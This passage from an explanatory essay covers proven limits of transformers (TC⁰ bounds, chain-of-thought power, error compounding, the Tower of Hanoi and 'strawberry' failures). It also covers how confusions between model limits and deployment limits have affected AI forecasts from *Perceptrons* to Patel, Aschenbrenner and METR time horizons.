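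ARC Prize now publishes scores for both set-ups but still defends the original, arguing that a future general intelligence should manage with only the notes it chooses to keep. This is a legitimate test, but a low score shows how well a model performs when its reasoning is discarded after every move, which isn't how people use ChatGPT and Codex.

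## Which limits can be proved from the architecture?

A transformer with 80 layers does 80 rounds of computation before it picks each token, whether it is asked for 2 + 2 or for the position after 300 chess moves. A longer input gives each layer more to process at once, but it doesn't add layers. William Merrill of New York University and Ashish Sabharwal of the Allen Institute for AI used this fixed depth to prove theorems about what transformers cannot do.

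### What can one forward pass compute?

The theorems compare a transformer to a circuit, which is a set of simple gates wired together without loops. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, so it can test, for example, whether most of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when the depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

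Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth, in a single forward pass. Each layer corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers does too. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits for an input of n tokens, and that the model answers without reading any of its own output. The resulting limits apply to exact answers on large enough inputs, so a transformer may still solve short cases of a problem outside TC⁰.

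Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that transformers have these limits because of the same parallelism that lets them train at a huge scale. Transformers train efficiently because they process all positions in a text at the same time, and any equally parallel architecture would probably have similar limits.

### Why is it hard to follow a sequence of swaps?

Put five cups in a row, labelled A to E, and swap them in pairs:

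| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Positions 1 and 4 | D C A B E |

Following n swaps one at a time takes n rounds. It is faster to combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combine those in pairs, and so on until one remains. This handles 1,024 swaps in 10 rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps. A transformer answering in one pass would need a method that takes the same number of rounds for any number of swaps, and nobody knows one. Counting the swaps would be enough to tell whether their number is odd or even, but not to find where cup A ends up, because that depends on their order.

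According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), tracking rearrangements of five or more objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, which allows circuit depth to grow with log n. Restricting the rearrangements to swaps doesn't make the problem easier, since four swaps are enough to produce any order of five cups. So if NC¹ contains any problem outside TC⁰, no transformer can track the cups in one pass for every input length. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows that working out a chess position from a list of moves is equally hard.

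Complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but they haven't proved it. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes proving such limits on TC⁰ as a central open problem. Such beliefs can turn out to be false. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that in October 2026 OpenAI's models refuted a different widely held belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

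Another version of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the text is, so *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaces TC⁰ with a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits provably can't even determine whether most of n bits are 1s. Tracking the cups is at least as hard, so a single pass can't do it once the input is long enough.

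### How long is long enough?

A large model reaches the theoretical limit only on very long inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that 32 layers are enough for problems like the cups on inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for up to about 440,000. About four more layers are enough for each doubling of the length. But these results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

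He and colleagues trained small transformers on a similar task with 60 possible arrangements and gave them the correct arrangement at every step during training. Without a chain of thought, a model with 2 layers stayed correct for about 8 steps, one with 4 layers for about 30, and one with 8 layers for about 110.

They also gave the task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The prompt gave an object's starting orientation and a list of rotations, and the model had to name the final orientation. Without chain of thought, no model scored above 3% even with four rotations, where guessing gives 1.7%. The theorem can't explain this, because a network with only 4 layers can learn to follow 30 steps. The models did just as badly on two easier versions that are inside TC⁰. Their failure on short lists therefore comes from training, though the architecture would also make them fail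 on long enough lists.

### What does a chain of thought add?

A model can get around the limit by writing down the order of the cups after each swap. That order becomes part of its input, so to work out the next one, the model needs only the order it just wrote and the next swap, which attention can retrieve. Five cups have 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case. Each pass still goes through the same number of layers, but the written order carries the result from the last layer back to the first.

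Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a chain of thought helps depending on its length. All their results assume a fixed number of layers and about log n bits of precision.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve | Which weights this is true of |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | All |
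| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (the class L) | All |
| About n | The cups, and anything else that a machine with a fixed number of states can do | At least one setting for each problem |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a power of n (the class P) | All for the upper limit, at least one for reaching it |

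Training cannot overturn the first two rows while the other facts stay fixed. The results about what chains make possible also assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling the numbers between layers. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that these results don't show that a transformer can learn to use its chain well.

In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers trained to write every intermediate arrangement got every answer right on sequences of up to 128 steps. When the researchers replaced those arrangements with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is chance. Qwen3-32B, with its full chain of thought, got only 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight. The theorem shows that a transformer can solve the task perfectly, but Qwen3-32B hadn't learned to.

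### Do errors have to compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that models which write one token at a time are bound to fail at long answers. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, and one wrong token ruins the answer, then

P(an answer of n tokens is right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, this is about 0.37 for n = 100 and about 0.00004 for n = 1,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that people have used this argument to predict a hard limit on what such models can do.

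The formula is correct if errors are independent, their rate doesn't fall, and nobody corrects them. Nothing in it is specific to transformers, and it would apply equally to a person copying out a phone book.

Errors spoil fewer answers when they come in clusters. If 1% of tokens are wrong because one answer in a hundred is entirely nonsense, the other 99 answers are perfect. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that errors are also unevenly spread because most tokens are easy, and cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context. But with this unevenness, the chance of a fully correct answer still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly. If 9 tokens in every 100 carry a 1% risk of error and the rest carry none, an answer of 100 tokens is right 91% of the time, but one of 1,000 tokens is right only 40% of the time.

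Correction makes a bigger difference. Suppose that a model working through a problem goes wrong with probability e at each step, and that once it has gone wrong, it notices and repairs the mistake with probability r at each later step. Over a long chain, the chance that it is on the right track settles at

r / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, this is about 95%, and it doesn't fall further as the chain grows. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) objects that a model cannot roll back an early error. A model can't delete a token it has written, but it can write that the earlier step was wrong, redo it and base its answer on the new version. *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes such corrections as routine.

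Errors can also make later errors more likely, which would be worse than LeCun's formula implies. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that a model which has written a wrong digit may continue as if its task were to produce wrong output. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an approximate formula for this, in which the failure rate at step t is q(1 + c)^(t − 1) and c measures the effect of earlier errors. If q is 1% and c is 0.05, the rate reaches 11% by the 50th step. The paper doesn't estimate c from data, though, so the formula only illustrates what could happen. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) combines the two effects, proposing that models correct their errors successfully until a task passes some threshold of complexity, after which accuracy falls quickly.

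The best evidence against a fixed error rate anywhere near 1% is that AI agents now finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. If such a task takes 100,000 tokens, LeCun's formula gives a success rate of at least 50% only when e is below about 0.0007%. Either fatal errors are that rare, or models repair most of the errors they make.

### What did "The Illusion of Thinking" show?

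The compounding argument should be strongest when a task requires a long, exact answer and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The Tower of Hanoi is such a task. The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. They asked models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini for complete lists of moves, without tools. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to almost zero. Near this point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most of their token budget was unused. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into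 "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. One problem was that the models could output only 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens a move, 12 disks take 4,095 moves and 41,000 tokens, while 13 disks take 8,191 moves and 82,000 tokens, so the models could not have written out the solution for 13 disks. The output limit is an auxiliary factor in Millière and Rathkopf's sense.

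Another problem was that the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up study, made the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues later removed these cases, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks.

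These corrections matter, but they don't explain the main result, because models began to fail on much smaller puzzles, at 7 to 9 disks. The solution for 8 disks has 255 moves and takes about 2,550 tokens, only 4% of the budget, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. In River Crossing, models failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the token limit and suggests that models chose to stop early. Some did write that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Stopping early would explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move 40 steps in. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they wrote it with very high accuracy, though in only a few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so this shows that the models could state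 the method, not that they could carry it out, which is what Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had tested. When the Apple researchers put the method in the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same point.

Randomness in choosing tokens doesn't explain the collapse either. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at 8 disks with the temperature set to zero, but under normal sampling it solved 18% of the 8-disk puzzles and didn't collapse until 9.

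LeCun's formula also fits the results badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, its error rate was about 0.17% per move, and at that rate it should have solved 8 disks about 66% of the time. With 10 disks it made more than 100 moves before its first mistake, but with 12 it made one before move 50. The error rate seems to depend on the size of the puzzle, not just on how many moves the model has written.

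This collapse doesn't follow from Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems. Each Hanoi move follows a simple rule, and the model writes a token sequence as long as the solution, so a model with suitable weights could produce all 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models did worse at River Crossing because large examples of it are rare on the web, which would make it a problem with training. They defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a maths exam without a calculator, which is a reasonable way to test whether a model can follow a procedure unaided. But the experiments tested only a few models from early 2025 and didn't vary their weights, which is too little to support a conclusion about fundamental barriers. It is still unclear why models that could state the method went wrong so early.

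### Why did models miscount the letters in "strawberry"?

For a long time, language models that could explain quantum mechanics often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation is how developers split text into tokens. The limits of a single pass don't explain the error, because counting is one of the things threshold circuits do best.

Most developers build the list of tokens with byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new piece, and repeats this until the list is full. Frequent strings become single tokens whether or not they mean anything. According to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The network receives only the ID numbers of these tokens,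 so it has to learn from its training text that "raw" contains one r and "berry" contains two. People rarely spell out common words in that text.

Developers choose the list of tokens before training starts. The same transformer architecture could read single characters, so limits caused by the token list don't come from the architecture. The list isn't a deployment choice either, because the weights are trained for one list and a company can't swap in another when it releases the model. At about four characters per token, reading single characters would make texts four times as long for the model, and attention would need about 16 times as many comparisons.

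Users can get around the problem by putting separators between the letters, which makes the tokenizer treat them separately. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) used this method to change how the text was split into tokens without changing the counting task.

Tokenization probably explains only part of why models miscount letters. In *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark of tasks involving individual characters, models averaged 50.3%. Their counting mistakes depended more on how many times the letter appeared than on how the word was split into tokens. The split should have mattered more if hidden spelling were the only difficulty, so keeping an accurate count seems to be a separate weakness. Both weaknesses have become less visible, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the strawberry mistake as something that happened "until recently". A model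 with a chain of thought can spell the word out and then count the letters one by one.

### Which proved limits still apply?

The limit on a single forward pass applies to every current transformer, but it matters mainly when a model has to answer without writing anything first. He and colleagues cite Jev, a model released in September 2026 that returns probabilities for a list of possible answers in one pass. It is meant for jobs such as sorting messages and blocking harmful requests, which rarely require many dependent steps. On a task like the cups, Jev would fail once the input was long enough, however well its developers trained it.

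Several alternatives to an ordinary chain of thought have the same limit. Filler tokens give the network more positions to compute with, but no more rounds. Models that refine a whole text over a fixed number of passes, or repeat their layers a fixed number of times, get only a fixed number of extra rounds. But Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can track the cups for any length of input if the number of repeats grows with log n. Most models have a fixed stack of layers, so this would need a different design.

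Models that write a chain of thought are still limited by its length. On a problem like the cups, the chain has to grow with the input, so no training method can shorten it to a few tokens for inputs of every size. Longer chains take time and money, and companies cap them. A harness can avoid much of that time and expense by letting the model write a short Python program that tracks the cups, since the program can run for as many steps as necessary. No chain of practical length can solve problems outside P, but neither can any other computer program that runs in a practical amount of time.

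The limit on a single pass also affects automatic checking. Some developers use a second model to grade each step of a chain of thought in one pass. Work by He and colleagues shows that such a grader can check a list of cup arrangements, because each arrangement follows from the previous one and a single swap. If the chain jumps from the first arrangement to the last, the grader would have to do all the missing steps in one pass, which it can't do for a long enough list.

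## How have these confusions distorted forecasts?

Forecasts about AI fail for many reasons, including misread trends and bad luck. A missed forecast is evidence of a confusion about limits only if its stated reasoning depended on mistaking a changeable limit for a fixed one, or the reverse. Very few forecasts whose dates have passed meet this standard, and the best-known example is more than fifty years old.

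### What did *Perceptrons* prove?

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such machines can compute. The machines they studied take in a grid of black and white points and calculate

output = 1 if Σ w_i φ_i(x) > θ, and 0 otherwise

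Each φ_i is a fixed yes-or-no test on some of the points. Training changes only the weights w_i and the threshold θ, and there is no other layer between the tests and the output.

Suppose a grid has two points, with one test for each, and the machine should output 1 when exactly one point is black. Each weight must then exceed the threshold θ, and θ can't be negative, because an all-white grid has to give 0. The two weights together therefore also exceed θ, so the machine wrongly outputs 1 when both points are black.

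Minsky and Papert proved, much more generally, that a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one of its tests looks at the whole grid. Suppose the grid has n points and the most that any test looks at is k. Rearranging the points doesn't change the right answer, so the weights can be averaged over every rearrangement. This turns the weighted sum into a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of black points. To give the right answers, the polynomial has to cross the threshold n times as that number goes from 0 to n. It can cross at most k times, so k has to equal n. They also proved that if there is a fixed limit on how many points each test looks at, no perceptron can tell whether a figure is connected on grids of every size.

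The theorems are correct and still hold for those machines, but one extra unit solves the two-point problem. If this unit's output, h, is 1 when both points are black and 0 otherwise, then x₁ + x₂ − 2h equals 1 when exactly one point is black and 0 otherwise. Researchers had known since the 1940s that networks with intermediate units can compute any logical function, but they lacked a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert wrote that in their "intuitive judgment" adding layers would be sterile, and they called testing this judgment an important research problem. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which trains the intermediate layers too, and networks trained this way learned to solve small versions of the odd-or-even problem.

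Many readers took Minsky and Papert's book to be about neural networks in general. They went from "cannot, with one layer of trainable weights" to "cannot, with any neural network", which is a clear example of the most common bad argument about AI's limits. Minsky and Papert were more careful. Their guess about deeper networks was wrong, but they labelled it as a guess. They also had some reason for it, since drawing an extra layer on paper was easy, but a widely used method for training one didn't appear for another 17 years.

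The misreading is a clear case of the mistake, but historians disagree about how much harm it did, and nobody can say how many years it delayed research. Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of the people involved, argued in 1996 that the popular "official history", in which the book ended research on neural networks for more than a decade, is too simple. Several groups had already given up on training deeper networks and moved to other work before 1969, while others, such as Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, carried on through the 1970s. Minsky and Papert wrote in 1988 that progress had nearly stopped before their book came out, for lack of theory.

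### Why did Patel expect learning on the job to take until 2032?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the most influential recent forecast based on something models can't do. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described spending perhaps a hundred hours building small tools with language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. Patel rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and couldn't get them to improve the way a new employee would.

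Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When he fails too, the teacher improves the notes for a third. Patel argues that no child would learn to play this way, yet users have no other way to teach a model anything.

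Patel knew about the obvious remedies. Models picked up Patel's style during a session, after seeing a few rewritten paragraphs, but lost it when the session ended. Summaries didn't fix this, because Claude Code would undo a hard-won improvement once the summary no longer included the reason for it. Patel thought software was a favourable case for summaries, since so much of it is text, and expected them to work worse in other fields.

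From this Patel made two forecasts, giving each even odds. By 2028 an AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. By 2032 it would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role, so that after six months an AI video editor would understand Patel's audience as well as a human editor would. Patel chose the later date because there was "no obvious way" to fit continuous learning into current models. Patel also estimated that if AI progress stopped altogether, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had said on the podcast that white-collar work should be automated within five years even if progress stopped.

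The saxophone comparison accurately describes the products Patel used, whose weights stayed fixed between sessions. It is less accurate about models, because developers can retrain them on what users do, as Cursor does every few hours. But Patel never claimed that the limit was permanent. Patel noted that GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier, and predicted a huge jump in the value of AI once continual learning works. Patel estimated that getting there would take about seven years of research. Even if that estimate turns out to be far too high, it would not be the same mistake as the misreading of *Perceptrons*.

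### What did Patel's critics say?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's podcasting tasks. An AI could even run the training loop itself. "This just isn't deployed as an easy-to-use feature," Greenblatt wrote. If that is right, Patel mistook the lack of a product for a limit of the model, at least for transcripts and clips.

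Nobody seems to have tried it on Patel's tasks, and attempts to fine-tune models on companies' own code have been disappointing, which is a reason to doubt it would work. People who expected that fine-tuning to succeed in 2023 made one of the few real cases of the opposite error, because they treated a hard training problem as a service that customers could simply order. One person's taste in clips may be easier to learn than a large program, but Greenblatt offered no test of this.

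Greenblatt also disagreed with Patel about what kind of gap separates models from people. People learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Current models are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt regarded both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. Greenblatt also doubted that human-level learning had to come first. A human lifetime of thinking takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. If models could learn as much as people do from the same amount of computation, they would quickly become far better than people. Greenblatt therefore expected AI to automate AI research before it matched people at learning on the job. Even so, Greenblatt's median date for AI to transform the world was also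 around 2032.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, accepted Patel's description of the limit. His only serious disagreement was over how quickly researchers would remove it. He gave human-like learning on the job a 50% chance by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He argued that once AI can write software better than any person, research speeds up, and an idea that might have arrived in 2032 arrives within months. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In it, developers start by adding a round of fine-tuning every week, then every day, and a more elegant method later replaces this.

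In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) thought much of the problem was a lack of effort. Mowshowitz suggested giving the model past edits at the start of each session, and writing the reason for an improvement in a comment beside the code, where Claude would see it before deleting anything. Mowshowitz also wrote that employers spend years training people, while hardly anyone had put comparable work into an AI tool. The argument is fair for preferences someone can write down, but less so for a skill like playing the saxophone. For that, Mowshowitz proposed writing a program that operates a robot, which gets the music played without the model learning to play. The post also quotes Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave substantial weight to long timelines but thought this sort of limit holds until somebody finds a trick, as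 had happened with reasoning.

### Could context do the job instead?

Patel repeated the argument six months later in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, this time citing the AI companies' own spending. They were paying experts to build practice environments for web browsers and Excel. Patel reasoned that if models would soon learn on the job, this spending was pointless, and if they wouldn't, human-level AI wasn't close. One example came from a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that image classification was easy to train for. Patel argued that nobody will build a separate training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

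Patel now expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. In the essay, Patel also considers the reply that practising common tools once, in training, is more efficient than having every copy learn them separately. Patel accepts this for browsers but not for knowledge specific to each company. That concession weakens the dilemma, because it makes spending on practice environments poor evidence of what the companies expect. Kokotajlo commented that in-context learning might be good enough, with agents taking notes as they worked out each new situation.

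Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar position in February 2026. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he argued that broad knowledge from training and learning in the context window might together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". A million tokens can hold what would take a person days or weeks to read. Amodei said programmers rarely complained that Claude hadn't worked at their company for a year, because it could read the code and learn in minutes what might take a new employee months.

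Patel objected that code is an unusual case, since a codebase already works as a written memory of the project. Amodei took this as support, because it showed that context can replace months of learning when the material is there to read. Both had a point, but they disagreed about how much of an ordinary job anyone has written down or could write down. In experiments with frozen models, text has worked well for facts and procedures but poorly for faint patterns. A video editor's sense of what bores an audience seems more like a faint pattern.

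Patel also pointed out that context windows had grown quickly until 2023 but much less since, and that people reported worse results when they filled them. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem. Companies have to train on longer texts and find memory for the cache, and quality suffers if they train on short texts and serve long ones.

Epoch AI thinks 40 million tokens might hold several months of work. With a cache like Llama 3's, that many tokens would take about 13 terabytes of memory, or more than 160 H100 chips for a single video editor. Newer designs may need far less. Amodei was right that no theorem forbids contexts this long, but "engineering" covers everything from changing a setting to running hardware that no customer would pay for.

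Amodei was relying on continual learning as well as context. Anthropic was working on it, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. Asked when an AI would be as good as a human editor with six months on the job, he guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds, and was at least 95% confident it would happen within ten. His guess covers early 2027 to early 2029, so neither his date nor either of Patel's can be checked yet.

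In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected superintelligence by 2030, after putting it at least "the better part of a decade" away earlier in the year. He changed his forecast because of the speed of progress on tasks with checkable answers and what this implied for AI research. This reasoning is close to Kokotajlo's argument, but later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel still maintained that the models' missing learning abilities make them less productive.

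METR provided new evidence for that argument. It spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution. If work on continual learning also doubled in speed, Patel's five to ten years would shrink to between two and a half and five. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson shifted strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, but thought a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress after that.

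### What did "unhobbling" predict?

Other forecasters expected large gains from removing limits like these. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the idea its popular name, "unhobbling", in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner wrote that models have great raw abilities but are "hobbled" in obvious ways. For instance, a model that has to answer a hard maths question at once is like a person forced to blurt out the first thing that comes to mind. Aschenbrenner expected progress from unhobbling, more computing power and better algorithms, and judged that together they made human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

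Davidson and three colleagues had already tried to measure such gains in a 2023 paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques of five types: tools, prompting, software scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and training on generated data. To compare them, they asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement:

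score(C, with the technique) = score(G × C, without it)

C is the compute used to train the model, and G is the compute-equivalent gain. If a prompting method raises a model's score as much as training it with ten times the compute would have, G is 10. Most of the surveyed techniques had a G above 5, and some were above 20. These figures came from published results rather than new experiments, and a technique that helped greatly on one benchmark could do nothing on another, so multiplying the gains together would be a mistake.

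The word "retraining" in the paper's title can mislead, because some of the techniques involve fine-tuning, which changes the weights, though typically for less than 1% of the original training cost. Aschenbrenner's term also doesn't separate changes to the model from changes in how it is deployed, since it covers both a better prompt and months of reinforcement learning.

Aschenbrenner named three gains that would turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues by the end of 2027. One was reasoning for much longer before answering. At the time, models could make good use of a few hundred tokens of thought, and Aschenbrenner hoped for millions, the equivalent of months of human work. Three months later, OpenAI released o1, which began to deliver this gain. But o1 needed large-scale reinforcement learning, so it took more than switching on an ability that models already had.

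The ability to use ordinary computer programs came more slowly. Anthropic released a first version of it in October 2024. The best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In February 2026 Amodei still said that reliability at computer use was one of the things holding back deployment. Sholto Douglas and Bricken of Anthropic had told Patel in 2025 to expect an agent that could handle someone's taxes by the end of 2026. That is only weeks away, and there seems to be no public test of the whole job.

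Aschenbrenner called the third gain onboarding. A model is like a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read any of the company's documents, and he expected very long contexts to fix this. Models can now read those documents and keep notes, which solves much of the problem as he described it, but they don't yet learn what Patel's editors learn in six months. Of the three gains, this is where the idea of unhobbling comes closest to treating a limit built into the model as a deployment setting, though the forecast has another year to run.

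Some gains come purely from deployment. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games jumped after engineers changed two settings. Anyone who had predicted the model's limits from its first score would have made the mistake Aschenbrenner warned about.

### How did forecasts compare with the record?

The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen would have done well.

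| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task done with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
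| A solution to a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

In December 2025, Patel expected AI companies to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. Seven months later, two companies were well on the way to that revenue, though their flagship models apparently still had frozen weights. This makes Amodei's claim that enormous revenue doesn't depend on continual learning look more plausible.

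Forecasters didn't always underestimate progress. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was 40% on FrontierMath, against an actual 40.7%, and was fairly close on most other benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a test of computer security skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Todd cites an estimate that progress has run at 70% to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario.

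The third row of the table uses METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same ones, and fits a curve to its chance of success on a task that takes people time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 24 hours has an 80% horizon of 6 hours. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works on it.

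*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The growth rate seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the same proportional increase in time horizon may not always be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for models barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from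 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Time horizons also don't measure whether a model can learn on the job, which was Patel's complaint. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its self-contained tasks to work a new employee or freelancer could do without knowing the project. Six months of experience would hardly help with such a task, so a model's inability to gain experience barely shortens its horizon. Horizons could therefore keep doubling without AI becoming able to do the video editing job Patel described.

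This may partly explain why models do worse in real workplaces. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam blames the messiness of real work, which includes missing background knowledge but also vague goals and results that are hard to check. METR's newer tests suggest that judgment matters too. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People who read a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of any office job are too optimistic because they ignore the test conditions, not because they mistake a limit built into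 the model for one that comes from deployment.

### How much of the underestimate came from this mistake?

Judging by the reasons forecasters gave, these confusions seem to have distorted forecasts very little. Todd blames forecasts that were too slow on two errors, neither of which involves a belief about what models can't do. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also misread steady progress at low scores. If a benchmark score doubles from 2% to 4% in some period, the same rate of progress takes it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

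Todd had also expected deployment to improve. Two of the four sources of progress in the original March 2025 argument were longer reasoning and better software around the model. All four kept working, but several of Todd's numbers were still too low. Forgetting about unhobbling can't explain those misses, because Todd had included it.

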